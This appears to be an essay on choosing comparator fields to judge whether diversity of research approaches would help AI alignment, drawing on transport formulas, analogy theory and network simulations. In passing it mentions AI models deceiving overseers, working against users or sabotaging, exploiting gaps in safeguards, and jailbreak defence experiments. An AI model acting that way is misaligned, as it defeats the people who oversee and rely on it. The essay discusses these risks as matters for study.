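# Choosing comparison fields for AI alignment research: which features of a field decide whether its lessons on diversity transfer

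## What a comparison with another field is meant to show

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than today's. The word "alignment" is also used more broadly. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three aims that it can refer to: that a system competently does the tasks people give it, that it does not worsen harmful social trends, and that a very capable future system does not pursue goals of its own at human expense. The definition above covers the first and third aims but not the second. Even those two can conflict. Training a model to make fewer false statements helps with tasks, but a researcher who fears AI takeover may object that, without specific countermeasures, a more competent model is also better able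 to deceive its overseers.

An approach is a line of research with its own assumptions and methods that could succeed or fail as a unit. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the third edition of an annual survey, lists several dozen candidates. Five of them give an idea of the range:

- Iterative alignment adjusts a model's behaviour by optimising its outputs during and after training.
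- Interpretability takes a model's internal computations apart to find out how it produces its answers.
- Debate sets AI systems to argue against each other, on the theory that true claims are easier to defend than false ones, so that people can get trustworthy work out of systems they do not trust.
- AI control assumes that a model may be working against its users, and designs procedures that get useful work out of it while preventing sabotage.
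- Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on concepts, such as agency and optimisation, that a plan for aligning very capable systems might need.

Effort is spread very unevenly across the candidates. The review estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment, a rough count that includes the teams finishing commercial models at most of the large AI companies. It estimates 15 for *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, a programme that prototypes alignment ideas others have overlooked.

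Researchers choosing what to work on and funders choosing what to support must therefore decide between the leading approach and a neglected one. Headcounts alone can't settle this, since an approach may be crowded because it is the best one. The choice depends on how much one more person would add. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the alignment organisation Resolution, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that many safety researchers at the big AI companies should leave for governments, because so many already work at the companies that each one adds less there. He was comparing employers, but the same reasoning about diminishing returns applies to approaches. However, a neglected approach may produce nothing until enough people work on it, and Resolution itself plans to build a team of "critical mass" size for each of its research bets.

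Alignment research has too short a record to answer the question alone. In an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Irving estimated that all the work so far amounts to a few thousand person-years, most of it on a handful of approaches. Nobody can rerun those years with the effort divided differently, and people most want results about systems more capable than any now running. So they use the record of another research field, called a comparator field, as evidence about what alignment research should do.

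The choice of field matters a good deal. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argues from the history of science that many important discoveries came from bits of evidence turned up by many different lines of attack. It cites histories of electrolysis and chemical atomism as examples. Irving's talk draws on theoretical computer science, where a few ideas made seemingly hopeless problems easy. Public-key cryptography, for example, rests on the realisation that some mathematical operations are easy to perform but hard to reverse. He thinks a new angle is more likely to transform alignment than it would be to transform a mature field, because researchers have attacked alignment from few angles.

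Irving told 80,000 Hours that the large companies do hardly any alignment theory because they have learned from decades of machine learning that experiment works. This is his account of their reasoning, not theirs, and he adds that they may be right. The machine learning record he describes supports staying with the method that keeps producing results, while the histories of chemistry and cryptography support a wider search. All of these records could be accurate, so the dispute is over which field alignment resembles in the respects that produced the lesson.

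### Diversity of approaches, of teams and of people

To carry a lesson about diversity from one field to another, we have to know what varied in the first field. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, found that ecologists, economists and energy planners all use "diversity" to mean some combination of three properties: variety (how many types there are), balance (how much there is of each) and disparity (how different the types are from each other). None is enough without the others. Twenty species of beetle make a less diverse community than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. An energy supply that gets 90 per cent of its power from one of three very different sources may be less diverse than one that draws equally on three more similar sources.

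For alignment research, diversity means how many approaches the field pursues, how evenly effort is spread over them, and how differently they would fail. The third part is Stirling's disparity, restricted to differences in how approaches fail, and it is the hardest to judge from a list of projects. For example, the Arb Research survey lists several interpretability methods separately, but it also describes a small theoretical programme which assumes that methods such as probing a model's internal states and steering them would both stop working if future AI ran on a different kind of computing substrate. If that is correct, the two methods count as one approach against this danger.

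Studies of other fields also use "diversity" to mean independent teams and methods, or varied people. Independent teams that test the same claim by different means protect a field against mistakes. If one laboratory's result came from a faulty instrument, another will probably fail to reproduce it. But confirmation from ten teams that an approach works on today's models doesn't help if the approach rests on an assumption that fails for later models. People with varied training or backgrounds may notice problems that a uniform group overlooks and may bring new approaches, but they may also all end up working on the leading one. Evidence that mixed groups solve problems better therefore doesn't support funding a neglected approach, and evidence for the value of replication doesn't support either mixed groups or neglected approaches.

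Starting researchers on different ideas does not guarantee that they will keep pursuing different approaches. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports a small experiment in which teams of five AI agents tried to protect a small language model, Phi-4-mini, against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Some teams started with no human idea, some with one idea shared by all five agents, and some with a different idea for each agent. After seven runs of each kind, neither sort of guidance had helped. The unguided teams finished highest, though the differences were within the margin of error. The experimenters then sorted every proposed method into one of eight families, measured how evenly the proposals spread over them, and found that the ideas had converged even when each agent started with a different one. The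 experiment therefore gives little information on what five lasting approaches would have achieved, and it covers only one kind of failure in one small model.

The other trial involved people. In 2022, Conjecture's programme Refine paid five participants for three months to develop research agendas radically different from existing ones. It sought unorthodox thinkers and avoided pairing them with established researchers, who might pass on their own assumptions. Four participants came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia, a mix the organisers noted as unusual. Adam Shimi, who ran the programme, reported in *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) that none of the five had met the target. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established work. He partly blamed recruitment. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for people who already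 followed the subject, so the applicants were alike in many ways and there was no prospect of a linguist or a sociologist among them. A trial with five people and no comparison group proves little about such programmes in general. Still, variety in nationality did not bring variety in approach, so counting nationalities would have been a poor way to measure it.

### The conditions and the cost

Suppose that a field has a leading approach and could move some of its people to an alternative. The move can pay when four conditions hold together:

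1. The leading approach may fail.
2. The alternative can succeed where the leading approach fails.
3. Researchers can recognise which of the two is working.
4. Enough time remains to switch.

People who argue for diversity tend to emphasize that existing approaches might fail. Conjecture's case for Refine, for instance, started from the view that no existing approach looked like a full solution. That is a reason to want alternatives, but it does not show that any particular one would do better.

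Whether an alternative can succeed where the leading approach fails depends on the assumptions behind each. The Future of Life Institute's *Portfolio approach to AI safety research* (2017) proposed that a line of research is worthwhile if it helps to cover the range of reasonable assumptions about how advanced AI will turn out. For example, it recommended more work on the possibility that advanced AI might consist of many separate modules instead of a single unified agent, because few people were working on it. Under this rule, an alternative can be worth funding even if it is less likely to succeed than the leading approach, provided that it does not depend on the same assumption. The rule assumes that the approaches share an aim, since a project that guards against AI takeover cannot replace one that makes a chatbot accurate, however different their assumptions are.

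Researchers must also be able to recognise a successful approach. An alternative that would have worked is of no use if everyone goes on believing in the leading approach, or if the evidence is so noisy that researchers abandon whichever approach has had a bad year. Because the aim is to recognise the best approach, diversity need not be permanent. A field may need only transient diversity, in which researchers pursue several approaches long enough to test them fairly and then converge on the best.

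The time condition covers everything that has to happen after the evidence comes in, such as retraining people, building tools and using the new method. Time was part of the reason Shimi had second thoughts about Refine. He thought that training new researchers, which leaves the hard questions to the next generation, might be right for a problem with longer timelines. Because he thought alignment had less time, and he had his own plan for tackling the questions directly, he judged that a better use of his effort.

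The drawback of diversity is that it leaves fewer people working on the leading approach. Stirling observes that diversity rarely comes without drawbacks, since deliberate diversification by definition gives resources to options that people otherwise rate lower. It can also sacrifice standardisation and economies of scale. The loss is small when the leading approach is so crowded that it would progress almost as well with fewer people, and large when it is short of people and close to a result.

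### Seven features that differ between fields

The conditions and the downside vary between fields, and seven features account for much of the variation. These features are effect modifiers, meaning they change the size or direction of diversity's effect on progress.

| Feature | Definition | Condition or cost it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback speed | How long researchers wait for evidence that an approach works (how far they can trust the evidence is a separate property) | Recognising what works; time to switch |
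| Adversarial or natural target | Whether the thing under study adapts to defeat the researchers' methods or is indifferent to them | Whether the leader fails, and whether the alternative fails with it |
| Whether the object exists yet | Whether researchers can examine the thing itself or only a stand-in for it | Recognising what works |
| Paradigm maturity | How far a field agrees on its problems, its methods and what counts as a solution | Whether the leader fails; recognising what works |
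| Field size | How many researchers the field has | The cost to the leading approach |
| Funding concentration | How much of the field's money its few largest funders control | Whether an alternative that fails differently gets support |
| Deadlines | Whether there is a date after which a solution comes too late | Time to switch |

An invented example shows how two fields can support opposite advice. One group of engineers is developing a coating to protect steel bridges from rust, and another is developing a coating for a space probe. Each group has a leading recipe with a 60 per cent chance of working if everyone works on it. In both groups, moving a fifth of the staff to an alternative recipe lowers that chance to 55 per cent, but the alternative would work in 40 per cent of the cases where the leading recipe fails.

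The bridge engineers can test a sample in a salt bath within weeks, and the bridges can wait ten years. If the leading recipe is bad and the alternative is good, the engineers have a 90 per cent chance of finding out and then a 90 per cent chance of switching in time. The probability that the alternative saves the project is 0.45 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 15 per cent. Splitting their staff raises their overall chance of success from 60 to about 70 per cent, so they should do it.

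No laboratory can reproduce the conditions the probe will meet, and its launch date is fixed. If the leading recipe fails, the engineers have only a 40 per cent chance of finding out, and then a 50 per cent chance of switching before launch. The alternative rescues the project less than 4 per cent of the time, which does not make up for the 5 points they lose on the leading recipe by splitting the team. Splitting lowers their overall chance of success to just under 59 per cent, so they should keep everyone on the leading recipe. A historian who studied only the bridges would conclude that diversity helps and give the probe's engineers bad advice, even though the recipes were equally promising in both cases.

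The answer changes again if the probe can carry both coatings, one on top of the other. Then nobody has to detect a failure or switch coatings, and if the layers do not interfere with each other, the chance that at least one works is 73 per cent. Some alignment work is layered in the same way. Irving describes the large companies' plan as a combination of training models to have good character, using AI to help supervise AI, and monitoring the results closely. An approach that adds a layer to such a plan can be worth pursuing even if it never replaces the leading approach, but it still has to work in cases where the other layers fail. It is unsettled whether partial protections add up like this. Irving describes one possible world where they combine into something that works, and another where a capable system searches out every gap and a partial solution mainly creates a false sense of security.

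## When a difference between two fields matters

The advice to the two groups of engineers depended on how soon they could test a coating and whether they could wait for the result, not on the size, weight or price of bridges and space probes. Similarly, chemists work with glassware and alignment researchers with graphics processors, and the two groups publish in different places and train their students differently. Someone applying chemistry's lesson on diversity to alignment can ignore any of these differences that isn't an effect modifier.

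A feature can greatly affect progress without modifying the effect of diversity. Suppose that better computers let any field solve ten more problems per decade, whether it backs one approach or five. Diversity would still add the same number of solved problems, so a comparison of that number across two fields wouldn't need to correct for computers. If better computers instead doubled the number of problems solved, whether they modified diversity's effect would depend on the measure. Where diversity had raised the total from 10 problems to 12, it would now raise it from 20 to 24, which is the same percentage gain but twice as many extra problems. People who compare fields therefore have to decide how to measure diversity's effect before they list the features that modify it.

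### The transport formula

To transport a finding is to apply it in a new setting after correcting for the differences that modify it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out which assumptions allow researchers to do this. Their simplest example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works differently at different ages, the average effect in Los Angeles is the wrong figure for New York. But suppose that the trial measured the effect in every age group, and that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. Then the New York effect is a weighted sum:

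effect in New York = sum over all age groups of (effect in the age group × share of New Yorkers in that group)

In Pearl and Bareinboim's notation this is

`P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)`

where y is the outcome, x the treatment, z the age group, and the asterisk marks New York. The "do" means that experimenters assigned the treatment, as opposed to people choosing it for themselves. All the experimental evidence comes from Los Angeles. New York contributes only its age distribution, which a census can supply, so nobody has to repeat the trial there.

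The same calculation works for research fields, with problems in place of people and feedback speed in place of age. In an example with invented numbers, pursuing several approaches at once makes no difference on fast-feedback problems, because researchers who start with a bad approach find out within weeks and try another. On slow-feedback problems, researchers lose years on each bad approach, so pursuing several at once raises the share of problems solved within twenty years by 15 percentage points. The comparison field has mostly fast-feedback problems, and alignment has mostly slow-feedback ones.

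| Kind of problem | Effect of diversity | Share of the comparator's problems | Share of alignment's problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast feedback | 0 points | 80% | 30% |
| Slow feedback | +15 points | 20% | 70% |
| Whole field | | +3 points | +10.5 points |

A historian of the comparison field would correctly report that diversity brought a gain of 3 points. Anyone who applied that figure to alignment without adjusting it would underestimate the benefit by more than two-thirds.

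The sum is valid only if slow problems in alignment respond to diversity as slow problems in the comparator field do. The bridge and the probe give a reason to doubt this. The probe group had slow feedback but gained less from an alternative, because it also had a fixed launch date and tests it could not trust. If a deadline changes what diversity does for slow problems, the analyst needs separate estimates for slow problems with and without a deadline. Seven features with only two values each make 128 combinations, far more than the handful of fields whose records people usually cite, so in practice analysts have to assume that most of the features act independently of each other or that only a few of them matter much.

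### Where the formula breaks down

The most serious difficulty for alignment arises when it has a value of the modifier that no comparator field has. Suppose that 30 per cent of alignment's problems have fast feedback, 40 per cent have slow feedback, and 30 per cent concern systems that do not exist yet and give no feedback until someone builds them. Diversity's effect on the success rate across the whole field is then 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 15 + 0.3 × an unknown number, or 6 points plus a term that no historical record contains. If diversity could change the success rate on the problems without feedback by as much as 20 points in either direction, its effect on the whole field could be anything from 0 to 12 points. Further study of the same comparator fields would make the figure of 15 more precise, but it would not reduce the uncertainty from the unknown term. For that, researchers need a theory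 of how the effect changes as feedback disappears, or a new comparator field that has worked without feedback.

Proxies cause a different problem. In a variation of Pearl and Bareinboim's example, neither city has recorded people's ages, and researchers have only a measure of language proficiency, which correlates with age but does not influence the treatment. Proficiency differs between the cities. If the two populations have the same ages but New Yorkers acquire language skills earlier, the Los Angeles result applies to New York without correction. If New Yorkers are older, the result may need correcting. The recorded figures fit both explanations, so researchers have to know why the populations differ, which they cannot learn from statistics alone. Metascience, the study of how research works, has to rely on such proxies. An analyst might use the time between submitting and publishing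 a paper as a measure of feedback speed. A field with slow journals would then appear to have slow feedback, even if its researchers learn the same day whether an experiment worked.

Diversity may also change the modifier. Pearl and Bareinboim give a parallel example of a drug that acts on heart disease partly by changing cholesterol levels. To predict the drug's effect in a new population, researchers have to weight by the cholesterol levels people there would have after taking it, not by their current levels. Paradigm maturity could work the same way. A field that starts funding five approaches may end up agreeing less about its methods than before, and the calculation requires that later level of agreement.

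Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of the causes at work and mark every mechanism that might operate differently in the two places. Leaving a mechanism unmarked assumes that it works the same way in both, and researchers need such assumptions to apply findings from one place to the other. If they have to mark everything, they can learn about the new place only by studying it directly. Someone who dismisses all comparisons because alignment is unprecedented is in effect marking every mechanism. To answer this objection, a defender of a comparison has to name the mechanisms that work alike in both fields and give reasons. Pearl and Bareinboim think researchers tend to avoid stating such assumptions because doing so invites criticism, whereas listing threats to a generalisation looks prudent.

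### Shared structure and surface likeness

Most people who cite another field argue by analogy, without calculating anything. For example, they might reason that chemistry resembles alignment in some respects and that pursuing many approaches helped chemistry, so it will probably help alignment too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) reviews what philosophers have said about when such arguments succeed. Known similarities between the two fields are called the positive analogy, and known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the familiar field that may or may not have a counterpart in the other. John Maynard Keynes introduced these terms in 1921, and the philosopher Mary Hesse built on them in the 1960s.

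Nineteenth-century chemists could not see atoms, and alignment researchers cannot examine the future systems they worry about. This similarity is part of the positive analogy between alignment and chemical atomism. The negative analogy includes the fact that atoms already existed, while the future systems do not. We don't yet know whether scattered pieces of evidence will fit together in alignment as they did in chemistry, so that question is part of the neutral analogy, and the argument depends on its answer.

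Counting similarities and subtracting differences does not show how strong an analogy is. Some similarities are irrelevant to the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so. A difference can even strengthen an argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which is some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. The argument is stronger for Mars 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer and so less like Antarctica, because cold makes it harder for life to survive. Likewise, if diversity helped in a field whose researchers had very little time, the lesson is more likely to hold in a field with more time, even though this difference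 makes the two fields less alike.

Hesse set two conditions for inferring that a feature of a familiar field also holds in another. The features the two fields share must be causally connected to that feature in the familiar field, and the fields must not differ in anything essential to that connection. Physicists once modeled the flow of heat on the flow of a fluid, and by Hesse's standard the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved. Critics replied that what counts as essential depends on the analogy's purpose.

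Paul Bartha (2010) takes this into account by starting from the particular conclusion. He requires whoever draws the analogy to state what connects the known similarities to that conclusion in the familiar field, and there must be no known obstacle to the same connection in the new one. For chemistry, the connection might be that each line of research turned up evidence the others would have missed, and that chemists could tell when the evidence fitted together. A critic can then ask whether today's AI systems provide evidence about the systems that matter, and whether alignment researchers could tell when that evidence fitted together. The features that Bartha's test picks out as critical are what statisticians call effect modifiers, so philosophers and statisticians give much the same advice.

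One fair objection is that people often reason well by analogy without knowing the causes. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and power to melt metals. He inferred that pointed metal would attract lightning as it attracted the fluid, although he knew of no causal link between this property and the other twelve. But Franklin was proposing an experiment, so he only needed the analogy to show that the experiment was worth doing. Nobody can run alignment research twice to check a lesson from chemistry, so the argument for applying that lesson has to rely more on the analogy.

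People who look for comparator fields from memory are also likely to think of the wrong ones. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds between different things, whether or not the things resemble each other, as with water in a pipe and current in a wire. She describes a 2015 experiment by Trench and Minervino, who asked people for a persuasive analogy to a situation with the same underlying structure as the plot of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70 per cent used the film, compared with 30 per cent when it did not. Someone looking for a field like alignment may therefore think first of other work on computers, and overlook a field that shares alignment's lack of feedback but studies rocks or diseases. Gentner adds that surface and structure often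 go together in ordinary life, and that experts are better at recalling cases that share only structure. A deliberate search that starts from the modifiers does not depend on surface and structure going together, or on expert recall.

### Tests of deliberate matching

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested whether people predict better when they compare cases systematically. Experts tried to predict the decisions made in eight conflicts. In the structured method, each expert thinks of as many similar past cases as possible, lists how each one resembles and differs from the target conflict, and only then rates its similarity on a scale. The expert also matches each case's outcome to one of the target's possible outcomes. The textbook chapter *Forecasting by analogy* adds that a facilitator derives the forecast from these answers using a set rule, so the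 experts who judge the similarities do not also choose the forecast.

Experts working without the method were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than chance, while 46 per cent of the structured forecasts were right. That improvement is worth having, but more than half of the structured forecasts were still wrong. Among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, 60 per cent of the structured forecasts were right. This figure may overstate the value of the method, because those experts may simply know more about conflicts. Collaboration between experts did not help.

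Using more cases can also help. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, studied private-equity investors, who buy stakes in companies that are not traded on a stock exchange. Forming a reference class of comparable past cases led to better investment decisions than relying on a few familiar analogies. Their other study tested a method they call similarity-based forecasting on film revenues. Lovallo explained in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’* that the forecast was based on ratings of how similar the target film was to each of 40 other films, using only a poster and a description of a line or two.

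The investment study supports using many cases, while the transport formula supports using cases that match on the modifiers. Which is better depends on whether the analyst knows the modifiers. If so, a distant case adds little except noise. Otherwise, a large class protects against having picked an odd case, but it averages over differences that matter. Both approaches are hard to apply to alignment, because its modifiers are uncertain and there is no class of 40 fields whose gains from diversity can be looked up like box-office takings. It would still be sensible to use several comparison fields, and to record how closely each resembles alignment before looking at what diversity did there.

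### How much context changes results

Choosing comparison fields carefully matters only if findings often fail to hold in new settings. *Examining the generalizability of research findings from archival data* (Delios, Clemente and colleagues, 2022) tested this in strategic management, the study of how companies make major decisions. It covered 29 published findings, all based on one large dataset about Japanese companies' investments abroad. One finding was that companies are less likely to put a plant in a country with high political risk. For each finding, the researchers repeated the original analysis on the original data, then ran it on years or countries that the original study had left out. This gave 42 tests in new periods and 10 in new countries.

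Only 45 per cent of the findings came out again from the original data. In the new settings, 23 of the 42 tests in other periods and 4 of the 10 in other countries supported the finding. However, the results look very different once we separate the findings that reproduced from those that did not:

| | Held in new periods | Held in new countries |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that reproduced in the original data | 16 of 19 | 4 of 7 |
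| Findings that did not reproduce | 7 of 23 | 0 of 3 |

Delios and colleagues conclude that these findings depended little on context. This is surprising because the field developed around the idea that what works for a company depends on where and when it operates. Findings that failed in a new setting had usually failed in the old one too, so what looked like sensitivity to context was often a weak original result. It is therefore worth checking whether other analysts can reproduce a result about diversity from the same records before asking whether it transfers to alignment.

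The study supports a narrower conclusion than its headline suggests. Ten tests in new countries are too few to say much about geography. Delios and colleagues also mostly checked whether an effect was statistically significant in the same direction, and an effect can pass that test even if its size changes a lot. Of the 20 findings with more than one new test, half showed more than negligible unexplained variation in effect size. Size matters for diversity because the benefit has to exceed the loss to the leading approach. In the bridge example, an alternative that rescued the project 4 per cent of the time instead of 15 would still have helped, but too little to justify splitting the staff.

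Delios and colleagues also asked 238 scientists to forecast the results. On average, the scientists expected 57 per cent of the findings to hold in a new period, and 55 per cent did. They could also tell to some extent which ones would. They were much too optimistic about the original data, expecting 71 per cent of the findings to reproduce. If this is true of other fields, experts' opinions about whether a result will transfer deserve some weight, and more than their confidence that the original result was right.

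Psychology gives a less reassuring picture. *Research in the Psychological Laboratory* (Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman, 1999) compared laboratory experiments with studies of the same topics in everyday settings and found that the two largely agreed. *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012) repeated the exercise with 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Across all of psychology, the correlation between laboratory and field effects was about 0.7, where 1 would be perfect correspondence. It was 0.89 in occupational psychology, which studies people at work, and 0.53 in social psychology (figures from Fradera, 2012, *How do occupational psychology lab experiments hold up in the real world?*).

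The average therefore hid a large difference between subfields. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the average falls considerably without the occupational studies. In 30 of the 217 comparisons, the field and laboratory effects went in opposite directions. This happened in only 2 of the 71 occupational comparisons and was nearly ten times as likely in social psychology. The Psychologist notes that, within occupational research, laboratory studies of performance evaluation carried over less well than other studies.

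Some of the gap between social psychology and management arises because social psychologists' laboratory effects were more often small, and a small effect needs only a slight change to reverse. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that context matters in social psychology and not in management. Mitchell found that large effects held up in the field more reliably than medium or small ones, and Delios and colleagues also found that a strong original result was a good sign. But the differences among Mitchell's subfields show that the success rate in one area of research is a poor guide to the rate in another, so the 16 out of 19 from strategic management does not give the chance that a finding about diversity will hold in alignment.

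Both studies also compared settings that are much more alike than chemistry and alignment. Delios and colleagues kept to Japanese companies and changed the decade or the country, and Mitchell compared studies of the same psychological topic inside and outside the laboratory. A large, reproducible benefit from diversity in a comparator field might be smaller in alignment and still be a benefit, but a gain of 3 points, like the one in the invented comparator, could easily become a loss.

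## What simulated research communities show about when diversity helps

Simulations of research communities can estimate diversity's effect at each value of a modifier, such as field size, which the transport formula requires and historical evidence rarely provides. A programmer can change the number of researchers, keep everything else the same, and run the simulation 10,000 times to separate the effect from luck. Historians have to compare different sciences, which differ in many other ways too. However, a simulation's estimate carries over to a real community only if the same mechanism works there.

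### How bad luck can end the testing of a better method

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman adapted a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, and many later simulations build on his version. He introduces it with four medical researchers who each choose between an established treatment and a new one, using whichever they think is better. They already know how well the established treatment works, so only trials of the new one can show which is better. Suppose the new treatment is better, and researchers A, B, C and D give this a probability of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. C and D then try the new treatment, while A and B stay with the established one.

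By bad luck, both trials come out slightly against the new treatment. Each of these results had a 40 per cent chance if the new treatment is better and a 60 per cent chance if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each one multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. D started with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or about 1.94. Her own result lowers them to 1.29, a probability of 0.56, and C's result lowers them again to 0.86, a probability of 0.46. The other three end up lower still. Nobody now uses the new treatment, so the researchers get no further evidence about it and never discover their mistake. The chance that both trials mislead them is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent.

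If D had not heard about C's result, she would have stayed at 0.56 and run another trial, which might have corrected her. Each researcher reasoned correctly from the evidence, but because everyone saw all the evidence, the group gave up the better treatment.

In the full model, the established method succeeds half the time and the new one slightly more often, at a rate of 0.501 in Zollman's runs. The researchers know that the new method's rate is either 0.501 or 0.499, but not which. In each round they all use their preferred method a fixed number of times, look at their own results and those of their neighbours in a network, and update their beliefs:

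`odds after = odds before × ((0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε))^(successes − failures)`

Here ε is how much better or worse the new method might be, and the successes and failures come from all the trials of the new method that the researcher has just seen. When ε is 0.001, a single success multiplies the odds by only about 1.004, and a batch of 1,000 trials of the better method has more failures than successes about 46 per cent of the time. A run ends when everyone uses the old method, or when everyone is more than 99.99 per cent sure that the new one is better.

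Zollman varied which researchers could see each other's results. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results, while in a cycle, the researchers form a ring and each sees only the results of the two people beside them. Cycles settled on the better method more often than complete networks, but more slowly. He then tested every possible network of three to six researchers. Among the six-person networks, the share of possible links that existed predicted success better than any other common network statistic, with fewer links predicting more success.

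Sparse networks were more reliable because fewer researchers saw each unlucky result. After disappointing results, four times as many people switched methods in the complete six-person network, where everyone saw everyone else's results, as in the most reliable network. When only one researcher was still testing the new method, that researcher was almost three times as likely to give it up in the next round in the complete network. In the sparse network, somebody kept testing the new method long enough for the luck to even out. Zollman later called this temporary variety in methods "transient diversity" and showed in a 2010 version of the model that strong initial opinions can produce it too. However, a community that combines strong opinions with sparse communication may never agree.

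### When less communication helps

Zollman wrote that the cycle beats the complete network at any setting of the model. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested this over a much wider range of settings, with success rates from 0.501 to 0.7, batches from a single trial to several thousand, and communities of 4 to 100 researchers, using at least 10,000 runs per setting. The complete network never did better than the cycle, but at most settings the two did equally well.

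With ten researchers and 1,000 trials a round, the cycle's advantage was under 2 percentage points when the better method succeeded at a rate of 0.51, and it vanished at 0.525 and above. It vanished because misleading results become rare as the success rate rises, and other researchers' results outweigh them when they occur. The chance that the better method produces more failures than successes in 1,000 trials is about 25 per cent at a rate of 0.51 and about 5 per cent at 0.525.

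The cycle's advantage was larger when batches were smaller. Researchers with small batches reconsider more often, so a short run of failures has more chances to put them off. They do not end up with less evidence, since communities need about the same number of trials to agree whatever the batch size. If real researchers behave similarly, a field that reacts to every preliminary result is more likely to drop a good approach than one that waits for large studies.

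In larger communities, the cycle's advantage in finding the better method shrank and the extra time it needed grew. With 100 researchers, 1,000 trials a round and a success rate of 0.501, the cycle found the better method in 100 per cent of runs and the complete network in 99.12 per cent. The complete network took 20 rounds on average and the cycle took 1,977. If a round lasted a month, the cycle would take about 165 years instead of less than two, for a gain of under one percentage point. Almost no field would meet the time condition for diversity in that case. The model's 100 researchers are all testing the same method, so they don't correspond to the total headcount of a real science.

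Rosenstock and colleagues distinguish the value of transient diversity from the value of less communication. In every model they discuss, a community needs transient diversity, which means that it keeps testing both methods for a while. Less communication is only one way to bring this about, and it helps only when the methods are almost equally good, the community is small and each batch of data is small. Researchers in those conditions are already short of data, so hiding some of it from them is an odd remedy. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer researchers who keep testing a method that looks worse, or stricter standards for how much evidence a community needs before it accepts or rejects a theory, both of which let everyone see all the data.

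A variant by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman supports this. In it, simulated researchers sometimes try the method that currently looks worse. The cycle does better when they do this rarely, and the complete network does better when they do it often. However, Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, points out that individuals may not explore enough if left to themselves. The explorer has to use a method that is probably worse, while everybody benefits from the results. A funder could pay people to explore.

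Zollman also accepts in his review that the value of diversity depends critically on how difficult the problem is. Pöyhönen (2017) reached the same conclusion with a different kind of model, in which researchers search a landscape of possible projects. Varied ways of learning, and learning from each other, helped only when the problem was hard enough. But "difficult" has a narrow meaning in these models. In Zollman's, it means that the evidence barely separates the methods. His model doesn't cover problems that are considered hard because nobody has a promising idea, since its researchers start with the right answer already among their options.

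### Other ways to keep approaches alive

Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, reviewed six families of models from philosophy, biology and the study of organisations. One widely used family represents a solution as a string of yes-or-no choices. A researcher who improves one choice at a time can find the best solution if the choices don't affect each other. If they do, the researcher often gets stuck at a local peak, a solution that no single change improves even though a better one exists. A group that quickly copies its best member then settles on one local peak and stops looking for better solutions.

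The review lists eight mechanisms that keep a group from doing this. The main ones are:

| Mechanism | How it delays agreement |
|---|---|
| Different starting beliefs | Researchers begin in different places |
| Different search strategies | They look in different directions, and some take larger risks |
| Sparse or intermittent contact | Subgroups develop their own solutions before they compare them |
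| Imperfect copying | A borrowed solution picks up changes on the way |
| Stubbornness | Researchers switch only for a large improvement |
| Mild distrust between groups | Each group gives the other's results less weight |

Smaldino and colleagues argue that these mechanisms all work by prolonging transient diversity, and that whatever prolongs it will improve the eventual solution but make the group take longer to reach it. The main exceptions are simple problems and groups whose members want different things. The benefits of the mechanisms also don't simply add together. Several studies found that a group that already has one of them does better with fast communication than with slow. Strong distrust can split a community into camps that never agree.

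Several mechanisms can sustain transient diversity, so someone studying a comparator field should measure that diversity directly. A field with excellent communication may still have kept many approaches in use because its researchers were stubborn. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) measures transient diversity in simulations by taking the average number of choices on which a pair of researchers differ in each round, then adding this up over the run. A community that stays varied for longer gets a higher total. An analyst could do something similar for a real field by estimating how evenly its researchers were spread over approaches each year, though this would not show how differently the approaches would fail.

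Experiments with people give the models mixed support. In one game, groups of volunteers combined ingredients into potions, and a successful potion could become an ingredient in a later one. Smaldino and colleagues report that over half of the partly connected groups got past the point where early choices trap players, but none of the fully connected groups did. However, when Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested groups on a complex search problem, the better-connected ones did better. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) recounts Mason and Watts's explanation that people copied their neighbours only partly and with errors. Simulated researchers often copy perfectly, so the models may exaggerate how quickly a well-connected field becomes uniform.

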